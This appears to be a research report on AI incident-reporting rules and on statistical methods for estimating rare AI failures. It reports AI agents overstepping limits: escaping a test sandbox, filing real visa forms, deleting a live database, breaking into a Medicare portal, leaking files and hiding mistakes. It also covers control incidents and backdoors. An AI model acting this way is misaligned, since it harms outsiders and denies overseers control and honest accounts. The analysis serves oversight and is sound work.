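New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 shorten the deadline to 72 hours, but only for events that meet essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout by an AI agent has clearly met that definition so far.

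### The European Union's two duties

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, report to national authorities instead. They have 15 days in most cases, ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

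The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* does not include them among the rules it describes as starting in August 2026.

A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face breach qualifies. Fischer and Presta say it arguably does not. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches but is not binding.

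OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. It filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). The article adds that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report.

Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing, *'AI must remain under human direction'* reports (Constantin, 2026). If they are right, Article 55 would not apply to the Hugging Face breach, because the breach began in a test. The Commission could reply that the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but OpenAI never meant its test to leave the sandbox.

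The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Constantin, who cites Euronews, OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the office judged that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | In force |
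| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | State authorities | 72 hours | Start in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful models | AI Office | "Without undue delay" | In force, with enforcement since August |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | 2 to 15 days | Commission proposed postponing most high-risk duties |
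| US federal practices | Developers that choose to follow them | Federal agencies | No legal deadline | Voluntary |

### The visa applications and the federal response

In 2026 Anthropic gave a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had remained secure. Anthropic reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

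The event was far below California's threshold, and its consequences were trivial. The failure behind it was more serious, because a model that replaces a broken practice system with a live one could do the same with a payment system.

The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. A few days later it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for this. Fischer and Presta note that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts, so for now the demand depends mostly on political pressure.

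The day after Michael's appointment, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. It introduces the term "control incident" for significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. The definition doesn't require harm to an outsider, so the visa applications look like a control incident. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

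Under the practices, companies should preserve evidence, find the root cause, check that containment works before restarting an agent, and notify affected parties and the government. But the definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directs, including through a backdoor. If an attacker triggered a hidden flaw in an agent, that might be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, but it would not primarily be a control incident. Hoefer says the task force's remit is broader and also covers hacks and jailbreaks.

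These practices could gain some legal force through California law. SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with a federal guidance document in place of its own reporting rules, if the document is at least as strict. A company that chose this route and then failed to follow the guidance would break state law. The October document would first have to qualify, though, and its reporting practices are voluntary.

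Congress has moved more slowly. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026, would define terms such as "vulnerability", "hazard" and "safety incident" and move toward federal reporting, starting with voluntary steps. The FRONTIER Act, from July, would set national standards for incident reporting and independent audits (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Fischer and Presta's account suggests that no reporting bill had become law by the end of November.

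### What companies disclose by choice

Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies. In September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intended) and six new cases. Agents in these cases had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden their mistakes (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

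When disclosure is voluntary, companies decide when to disclose. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only because a newspaper asked.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information privately through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Unlike the laws above, their agreement covers exploitable flaws that have not yet harmed anyone. Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used, so outsiders cannot tell whether a flaw found at one company leads to repairs at the others.

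### GovAI's proposals

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the think tank GovAI in September 2026, proposes seven changes. Mandatory reporting would extend to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make agents easier to trace to their owners, which would have helped Hugging Face identify its attackers. They would also have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they made those repairs and that other companies learned from the incident. Governments would try out safe harbours, which give a company some legal protection in return for an early and candid report.

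Including near misses would probably do the most to reveal hidden flaws, because reporting would no longer depend on someone getting hurt. It could also give officials more reports than they can review. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and a safeguard stops an agent from exceeding its permissions in one of every 10,000, that company would have 100 possible near misses a day, or 36,500 a year. Mission Local reports that around 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a rule that counted each agent separately would record that attack as around 700 events. A workable rule might require full reports on the most serious near misses and only monthly totals for the rest.

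Reporting deadlines usually start when the company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time. GovAI's demand for better data might narrow this gap. OpenAI told Australia's government 84 days after its agent broke into the country's Medicare portal, but the company took about 58 of those days to notice the break-in. A 72-hour deadline, counted from discovery, would have cut the delay only to about 61 days. According to Hoefer, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia's police in July also went undetected until late September.

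Reports can also expose flaws that nobody has repaired. A government file describing these flaws would be valuable to a spy or thief, and officials may have no secure way to receive the reports. OpenAI, for example, sent its Medicare report to a public inbox. California restricts access to reports about internal use and omits from its yearly summary any information that would endanger a developer's cybersecurity. This protects the developer, but it may also leave other companies without the details they need to find the same flaw.

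Companies may also fear liability because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as another safety team. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) therefore favours protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests a deposit that developers get back gradually as they participate in good faith.

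How much a safe harbour disadvantages victims depends on what it protects. If it excused the harm itself, careless companies could escape responsibility by reporting it. If it only kept the report out of court, victims could still sue using other evidence. US aviation law similarly prevents people suing for damages from using the official accident investigators' report as evidence, but they can still obtain the underlying facts. The narrower protection seems the better compromise, though it gives a company worried about the consequences less reason to be frank.

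### Starting with security incidents

US regulators had to fight for the power to publish data on dangerous consumer products, and they have never tracked software this way. McGregor proposes that governments avoid part of this fight by collecting data only on security incidents at first, because records of harm invite lawsuits. McGregor also advises them to label the data explicitly as security data, and to widen the collection once they have the staff and experience.

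This is a sensible political strategy, and it would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins. It would probably miss the visa applications and the false police tip, which involved no security failure. The label also doesn't remove the legal risk, because people who lose money or private data in a security breach can sue too. The more than 20,000 Instagram users whose accounts Meta's chatbot may have exposed are one example.

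### Can AI copy aviation's confidential reports?

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington, DC, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, then set up a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the space agency NASA took over in 1976. NASA removes names and identifying details before adding reports to a public database. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, and it generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes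 or accidents, and separate investigators handle accidents.

Some of this would transfer easily to AI. NIST writes standards and does not punish AI companies, so it could fill NASA's role better than the EU's AI Office, which can impose fines. Removing names from reports would hide AI companies less effectively than it hides flight crews, because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft but only a handful of companies train frontier models. Anyone who read about an agent filing visa applications could soon guess whose it was.

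Confidentiality does not help a company report an incident it has not noticed. A pilot who descends too early usually knows it by the end of the flight, but OpenAI took weeks to learn what its agents had done. Aviation also backs up voluntary reports with compulsory accident investigations, which AI lacks. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Lee Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes a similar combination for AI, with mandatory, voluntary and public reports.

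The largest difference between aviation's reporting scheme and the AI rules may be who files the report. Aviation's scheme relies on individuals, who gain protection by describing their own mistakes, and a pilot can report a near miss and keep flying for the same airline. The AI rules mostly address companies, whose lawyers will review every report before it is filed. SB 53 protects some employees who warn the authorities, and the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, but an engineer who uses either is accusing an employer.

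## What can incident records tell us about rare disasters?

Until better reporting rules take effect, anyone who wants to estimate the risk of an AI disaster has to rely mostly on public incident records. The number of incidents in such a record depends on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × chance that a harmful event enters the record

Analysts might measure exposure in conversations, for example, or in miles driven. The table shows two years in the life of an imaginary system.

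| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 400 million | × 4 |
| Harmful events per million uses | 10 | 4 | × 0.4 |
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 1,600 | × 1.6 |
| Share that enter the record | 10% | 12.5% | × 1.25 |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 | × 2 |

The count doubled even though harm per use fell by 60%. Someone who saw only the two counts could not tell this apart from a year in which use stayed level and harm per use doubled.

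Something similar happened with self-driving cars in the United States, where companies must report certain crashes to the government. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimate that the cars' total mileage grew faster, from about 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell by about 42%. The mileage is less certain than the number of reports because they extrapolated the 2025 figure from announcements by Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using either estimate alone would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles, both below the 2024 rate of 9.4.

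### How harmful events drop out of the record

No such reporting rule covers most AI harm. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harmful event and a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system contributed to it, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident.

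The losses multiply because each filter acts only on what the previous one let through. If each of the six filters lets through half the events that reach it, one in 64 (1.6%) ends up in the database. If each lets through 60%, 4.7% end up there, so the number of recorded events triples even though the AI systems have not changed.

Some events are much more likely to be recorded than others. A chatbot's shocking reply to an English-speaking user may be widely reported within a day, but a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes may run for years without anyone connecting their refusals to it. For hidden security flaws, detection is probably the hardest step, since a thief who copies data has every reason to leave no trace.

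A disaster would probably get through most of the filters that keep small failures out of the database, although investigators might not realise that AI was involved. Recording disasters more reliably than small failures also distorts the record. Suppose that 1,000 small failures and one disaster occur, and that the database captures the disaster but only 1.6% of the small failures. Until the disaster happens, the database contains only small failures, so disasters look impossible. Once all these events have occurred, it contains 16 small failures and one disaster, which makes disasters look about 60 times as common, relative to small failures, as they really are.

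### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for testing whether a particular kind of harm is getting worse. The analyst first defines the harm and the people or activities at risk, then estimates both harm and exposure in two periods. Direct measurements are best, followed by combinations of partial sources, and then expert judgement. If the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst gives no estimate.

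The result is one of four labels, or "unclassifiable" if the estimates are too uncertain to tell. A problem is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, and "receding" if both are falling. It is "mitigating" if exposure is rising while harm per exposure falls, and "concentrating" if exposure is falling while harm per exposure rises.

The main example is US users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, a sixfold rise. Using figures from OpenAI and data on web traffic, the team estimated that such conversations grew from 4 million to 12 million. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it grew from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of conversations that were harmful fell from 60% to 33%, but their number rose by two-thirds.

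The team gives this a 59% chance of being "mitigating", 32% of being unclassifiable and 10% of being "escalating". Even that may be too confident, because the estimate applies OpenAI's measurements of ChatGPT to every other chatbot. OpenAI also tested ChatGPT on especially difficult conversations, so the harmful shares are probably too high for both years.

Comparing two periods removes some errors. If a database captures 2% of events in both periods, the ratio between its counts is the same as the ratio between the true numbers. But this works only if the share stays constant, and it may not have, because public interest in AI has changed and can affect how many events are reported.

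The method gives no answer for AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial companies. A search of the AI Incident Database found one match in the first year and two in the second. In Verizon's annual survey of data breaches, the number of breaches fell from 117 to 50 at large financial companies but rose from 927 to 1,300 across the whole sector. No public source counts the attacks that used AI, and attackers do not announce their failures, so exposure is unknown. Giving no answer is sensible here, but it makes the method least useful for deliberate attacks, where a hidden flaw could do the most damage.

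### What the Agent Incident Registry's 24% measures

The main population of the Agent Incident Registry is 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this share is not a reliable estimate of how often agent failures cause harm, because it mostly reflects how the events became public, as their breakdown shows.

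| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 56 | 44 (79%) |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 (89%) |
| Responsible disclosure | 164 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 (1%) |
| All | 336 | 81 (24%) |

In a responsible disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a product reports it so that the maker can fix it, usually before anyone has been hurt. In the registry's full catalogue of 487 records, only 2 of the 199 responsible disclosures involved realized harm. If researchers had disclosed twice as many flaws in the main population, with the same results, the overall share of records with realized harm would have dropped from 24% to 17%, even though agents would have been no safer.

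One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them with realized harm. The share of records with realized harm is 31% without that site and 40% without the ten largest sources. None of these percentages is a failure rate, because the registry does not count tasks that were completed without incident.

The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Realized harm appears in 8% of the records about simple assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems, but this gap is weak evidence that autonomy is dangerous because the two groups have different mixes of sources. Only 7 of the 83 assistant records came from real attacks or safety failures, compared with 33 of the 59 for autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full catalogue to give both groups the same mix of sources, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for autonomous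 systems.

Autonomy may still make systems more dangerous. If autonomous systems attract more real attacks or have more accidents, the reweighting leaves out that part of their danger. The registry data can't be used to separate this effect from researchers' choices about what to study.

### Do company filings fill the gap?

Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about "material" risks, those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. They can be liable for misleading statements, so their filings might seem a more complete source than the news.

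*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that the companies involved made before and after each one. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, which include security vulnerabilities, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or democratic processes. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

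The figure of one half depends on how closely a disclosure has to match an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted risks into 24 types. With seven broad categories, 42% of incidents still have no matching disclosure. If a mention of any AI harm counts as a match, 26% have none.

Disclosing a type of risk is also different from reporting an event. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) linked 307 incidents in the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies and searched each company's main filings for the following 12 months. The filings specifically mentioned four of the incidents, and for three more they mentioned a related lawsuit or other legal consequence. For another 278, they had only general language about the technology or the kind of harm, and that language matched both in just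 84 cases.

To check whether their search had missed anything, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents and found no further disclosures. They did not look at earnings calls or press releases, and they stress that leaving an incident out of a filing does not mean a company broke the law.

The incidents that did appear in company filings had usually led to legal action or cost the company a lot of money. They included reported effects of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business. Filings may therefore be a reasonable place to look for AI failures that are very expensive for a listed company. Losses to outsiders may appear only once the victims sue, and flaws that have not yet caused a loss will seldom appear.

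### Are AI systems getting safer per use?

In their report on insuring AI agents, Trout and colleagues argue that incidents are becoming rarer relative to use, while the worst ones are becoming more severe. To support the first claim, they built one index of incidents and another of usage, and set both to 1 in 2023. The incident index combines public incident reports, lawsuits, and OpenAI and Anthropic figures such as those on banned accounts. The usage index combines user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen by about 80%.

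The team recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two data sources each time, and the ratio fell in 44 of the recalculations. This shows that no single source is responsible for the result, but the test cannot correct a bias that many of the sources share. If incidents in 2025 were only a fifth as likely to enter the record as in 2023, that would explain the whole decline. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting is the dominant bias in the public incident data, as AI failures become too routine to make the news.

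Other listed biases work in the opposite direction. A company that invests in better detection will ban more accounts even if its users behave no worse. Usage is also hard to measure because newer models can consume far more computing for the same task, which inflates the apparent number of opportunities for harm.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the comparison. Public incidents roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025 while business spending on AI models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar spent fell by 91%. The ratio of OpenAI's moderation figures to messages sent to ChatGPT fell by only 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. The self-driving and self-harm estimates also suggest less harm per use, but they are not fully independent support because McGregor of the AI Incident Database is an author of both studies. Incidents per use have probably fallen, but three years of such mixed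 data cannot support a figure as precise as 80%.

The evidence for growing severity is weaker. The report contrasts a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with wrongful death lawsuits in 2025. A few examples cannot establish a trend, and the worst incident on record will tend to get worse as incidents accumulate, even if each new incident is no more likely to be severe. If one incident in 1,000 is disastrous, a record of 100 incidents has a 10% chance of containing at least one disaster, while a record of 2,000 has an 86% chance. More capable agents could well cause larger losses, but these examples don't show that they already have.

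The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and many of the others work for insurers and brokers. Both claims suit a business that sells AI insurance, since falling incident rates make the risk look insurable and growing disasters give customers a reason to buy cover. But the report also has academic authors, and its appendix lists most of the weaknesses described here. The report acknowledges that the falling ratio does not measure the absolute level of risk or how losses are distributed, which matters most for rare disasters.

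### Attackers who are missing from the record

Past incidents may also be a poor guide because the attackers who cause most incidents are not those who would cause the worst ones. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) studies this possibility mathematically. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the views in the paper are their own.

If many financial firms rely on one AI model, criminals who want money will usually prefer easier targets, because the shared model is well defended and an attack on it would bring a strong police response. A disruptor, such as a hostile state, wants to cause damage and cares less about the difficulty or the response. The shared model becomes more attractive to a disruptor as more firms depend on it.

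Their theorem concerns expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Suppose a disruptor hits the shared model with probability p and causes a loss of M, and the loss in every other case is at most B, where B is less than M. If the worst cases being averaged make up a share of p or less, their average loss is exactly M.

Suppose p is 1%, M is $10 billion and B is $50 million. The worst 1% of cases are then all disruptor attacks, with an average loss of $10 billion. The worst 5% have an average loss of at least $2 billion, and profit-seekers account for no more than $40 million of that average. An analyst could study thousands of ordinary thefts in detail and learn nothing about p or M.

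Nagaraj and Lee's theorem assumes that disruptors strike with a fixed probability, so a long enough incident record would eventually reveal both how often they strike and how much damage they do. If that probability is 1%, a record of 300 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one such attack. The theorem therefore doesn't prove Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion that estimates from incident history are biased "for an incentive reason rather than a small-sample one", which would mean that a longer record would not help.

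Past records stay misleading if disruptors are waiting to attack, perhaps until a war or until enough firms depend on the same target. In another of the paper's results, the probability of attack therefore rises with the number of firms. Records from years when few firms used the shared model would then understate today's danger, however many years they covered. This is a good reason for caution, but it rests on assumptions about attackers' motives and costs, which nobody has measured. The paper's numbers are meant only as illustrations.

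The limit on losses caused by profit-seeking attackers is also doubtful. The Binance thieves took about $6.3 billion, apparently for the money, so we can learn something about extreme losses from records of thefts. Accidents such as the CrowdStrike outage also matter, and Nagaraj and Lee treat them separately.

### What the records can establish

When data are missing, an analyst can still work out the lowest and highest answers that the missing data allow. Srivastava and Sah suggest applying this approach, called partial identification, to incident databases, citing work by the economist Charles Manski.

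Suppose a regulator asks 1,000 firms whether an AI agent caused them a serious loss last year. Of the 800 that answer, eight say yes. If none of the 200 firms that did not answer had a loss, the true share is 8 in 1,000, or 0.8%. If all of them did, it is 208 in 1,000, or 20.8%. The gap between the two bounds always equals the share of firms that did not answer, here 20 percentage points.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the firms that didn't answer, and this method makes that assumption explicit. If those firms were at most five times as likely to have had a loss as the firms that answered, then at most 5% of them, or ten firms, had one. The upper bound then falls to 18 in 1,000, or 1.8%. Someone who thinks five is too low can use a higher number.

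Kumar and colleagues calculated bounds of this kind for uncertain labels. They judged that an AI agent had acted in 380 of the registry's records, and 33% of these involved realized harm. But for 113 records in the full catalogue, it was debatable whether the agent or someone else was responsible. Depending on how these are assigned, the share involving realized harm ranges from 27% to 42%. This range reflects disagreement about events in the registry and does not account for events missing from it.

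Nobody knows how many events are missing from a public incident database, so its records give a lower bound on total harm but no useful upper bound. Mengesha and colleagues use the lower bound to rule out any estimate of total harm that is smaller than the harm already recorded.

Records are much better at showing that something can happen, because one well-documented case is enough. After Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, developers could no longer assume that an agent told to change nothing would comply. Records are less useful for learning which safeguards work, because news reports seldom cover safeguards that held. For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources had no information on how the safeguards had performed.

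Comparing records with existing tests can also show what the tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents. In every test, an attacker has hidden instructions in material that the agent reads. The tests cover only three of the registry's 12 categories of system. The registry also contains 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused harm. In some of them, agents ran destructive commands or published material without being asked. An agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still fail in these ways. To find such failures in advance, developers would need tests that vary an agent's workload, permissions and starting conditions without any malicious text.

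## How can the chance of an unseen failure be estimated from tests?

Suppose that a developer runs n tests on a system and every one goes well. The system may still have failures, but the number of tests limits how common they can be. With a failure rate of p, n independent tests all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. To find a 95% upper bound on p, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

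p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if n tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of runs of n tests would have no failures. A million tests without a failure give a bound of three in a million, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure.

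The true rate could be anywhere below the bound, so the rule is a poor way to compare two systems that both look safe. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to avoid a coding mistake that can leak a secret. In 2,000 samples, neither the original model nor the fine-tuned one would typically make the mistake, so both would get the same bound of 0.15% and the comparison would not show whether the fine-tuning helped. It took a few hundred thousand samples to show that it did.

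Better methods get more information from each test. Some measure how close the system came to failing, and others make failures more common during testing and then adjust the estimate to account for that.

### Forecasting from the worst test queries

The method that Jones and colleagues published in February 2025 uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled response to it is bad. A query can have a tiny elicitation probability and still reveal something about the queries that nobody has tried. The method has four steps:

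1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries. If the bad output is one specific sentence, the model's own token probabilities give p directly, however small it is. For a broader kind of bad output, the tester has to sample many responses and count.
2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, work out S, the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
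4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in deployment.

In a deployment of n queries, the worst one should be at about the level that a share 1/n of queries reach. Call its score Q. Putting S = 1/n into the line gives

−log n = aQ + b, so Q = −(log n + b) / a

and undoing the score gives the forecast, p = exp(−exp(−Q)). The paper prints this formula for Q with the sign of b reversed, although the line above it is correct.

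Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. These two points are enough to draw a line, though the real method fits the line to ten points.

| Number of queries | −log p of the worst | Its score | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
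| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.41 to the score, which is the same as cutting −log p by a third. (With the sign of b reversed, the forecast for 10,000 queries would be 0.99 instead of 0.002.)

Slightly less dangerous queries add to the risk from the worst one. If users send each of the 100,000 queries once, the chance of at least one bad response is about 10% on this line. Yet a developer who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have seen no bad responses.

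The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random draws follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, log S falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues assume without proof that elicitation scores behave this way, by analogy with how predictably language models improve during training.

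The researchers tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each question. For four Anthropic models, the researchers then used small batches of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger batches. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

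Across all the batch sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. The average error was about 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so the other forecasts must typically have missed by a factor of a thousand or more. In most of those cases, the forecast and the true probability were probably both tiny, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated it 72% of the time, which suggests that ordinary queries are a poor guide to the worst ones.

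Most of these forecasts concerned one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers counted any response that contained a key piece of the dangerous information, and sampled each query at least 100 times. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query in the larger batch would have an elicitation probability above one half. The researchers also tested which of 100,000 sets of developer instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in that test was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve, but a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in practice.

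The line is fitted to only ten points, so a little luck in the test set can change the forecast. If the worst query in 1,000 had come out at 0.00005 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have dropped from 0.017 to 0.006. The experiments also never extended the line by more than three powers of ten. Going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones means extending it by six, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

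### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling estimates the rate of a rare failure by drawing tests from a source in which the failure is common. Suppose one normal input in a million causes a failure. A tester builds a source that produces each failing input 100,000 times as often as normal use does, so one input in ten fails. In 1,000 inputs from this source, the tester sees about 100 failures. Each counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, so together they count as 0.001 failures in 1,000 inputs, an estimated rate of one in a million.

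In general, let p(x) be the chance that normal use produces input x, q(x) the chance that the special source does, and F(x) equal 1 if x causes a failure and 0 if it doesn't. Then

P(failure) = average of F(x) × p(x) / q(x), over inputs drawn from the special source

The special source produces x with probability q(x), which cancels the q(x) in the denominator and leaves the sum of p(x) over all failing inputs. This holds for any special source that can produce every failing input. In practice, a poorly chosen source still makes the estimate unreliable, because it may almost never produce the failing inputs that contribute most to the sum.

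*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced the test that later work has built on. Wu and Hilton used small language models with one, two and four layers, and fed them random strings of tokens of eight kinds, such as Python code fragments or Spanish words. They counted it as a failure when the model picked one particular unlikely token as its next output, which was harmless. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each combination of model and input type to find target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Then they gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs, too few for random testing to reliably produce even the most common of these tokens.

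The two importance samplers both search for input tokens that make the target more likely. One adjusts each position in the input separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together. Adjusting positions separately did best on the one-layer model and the random walk on the two larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations.

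Wu and Hilton also tested methods that need no failing inputs. The main one records the model's internal activity just before it chooses a token, and splits each record into two parts. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,000 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the tester counts how many of these would produce the target. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which isn't quite true. It did better than random testing but worse than importance sampling.

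### Reaching a rare event in stages

Splitting breaks one very unlikely event into several fairly likely steps. The tester needs a score for how close the system is to failing, and a series of rising levels of that score, the last of which is the failure itself. Then

P(failure) = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × … × P(fail, given the level before)

The tester starts with 1,000 runs, keeps the 100 or so that reach the first level, and copies them to get back to 1,000. The tester then varies the copies at random, without letting them fall below that level, and repeats the process for the next level. If there are six levels and one run in ten reaches each level from the one before, the probability of failure is 0.1^6, or one in a million.

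This method can need far fewer runs than random testing. With 1,000 independent runs at each of six levels, each factor of one in ten has a relative error of about 9.5%, and the product of all six has a relative error of about 23%. Random testing would need about 18.5 million runs, instead of 6,000, to estimate a one-in-a-million failure as precisely. The reduction is smaller in practice because copies of the same run resemble one another.

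Splitting is hard to apply to text because changing one token can completely change the model's output. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (July 2026) instead vary the model's internal activity, which can change by small amounts. Their score is the gap between the target token and the strongest alternative. They use the same small models and random strings as Wu and Hilton, so the results are directly comparable. However, the method can reach patterns of activity that no actual text would produce. It also relies on a distribution fitted to normal activity, and the fit is sometimes poor in the tails.

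### How to score an estimate of something rare

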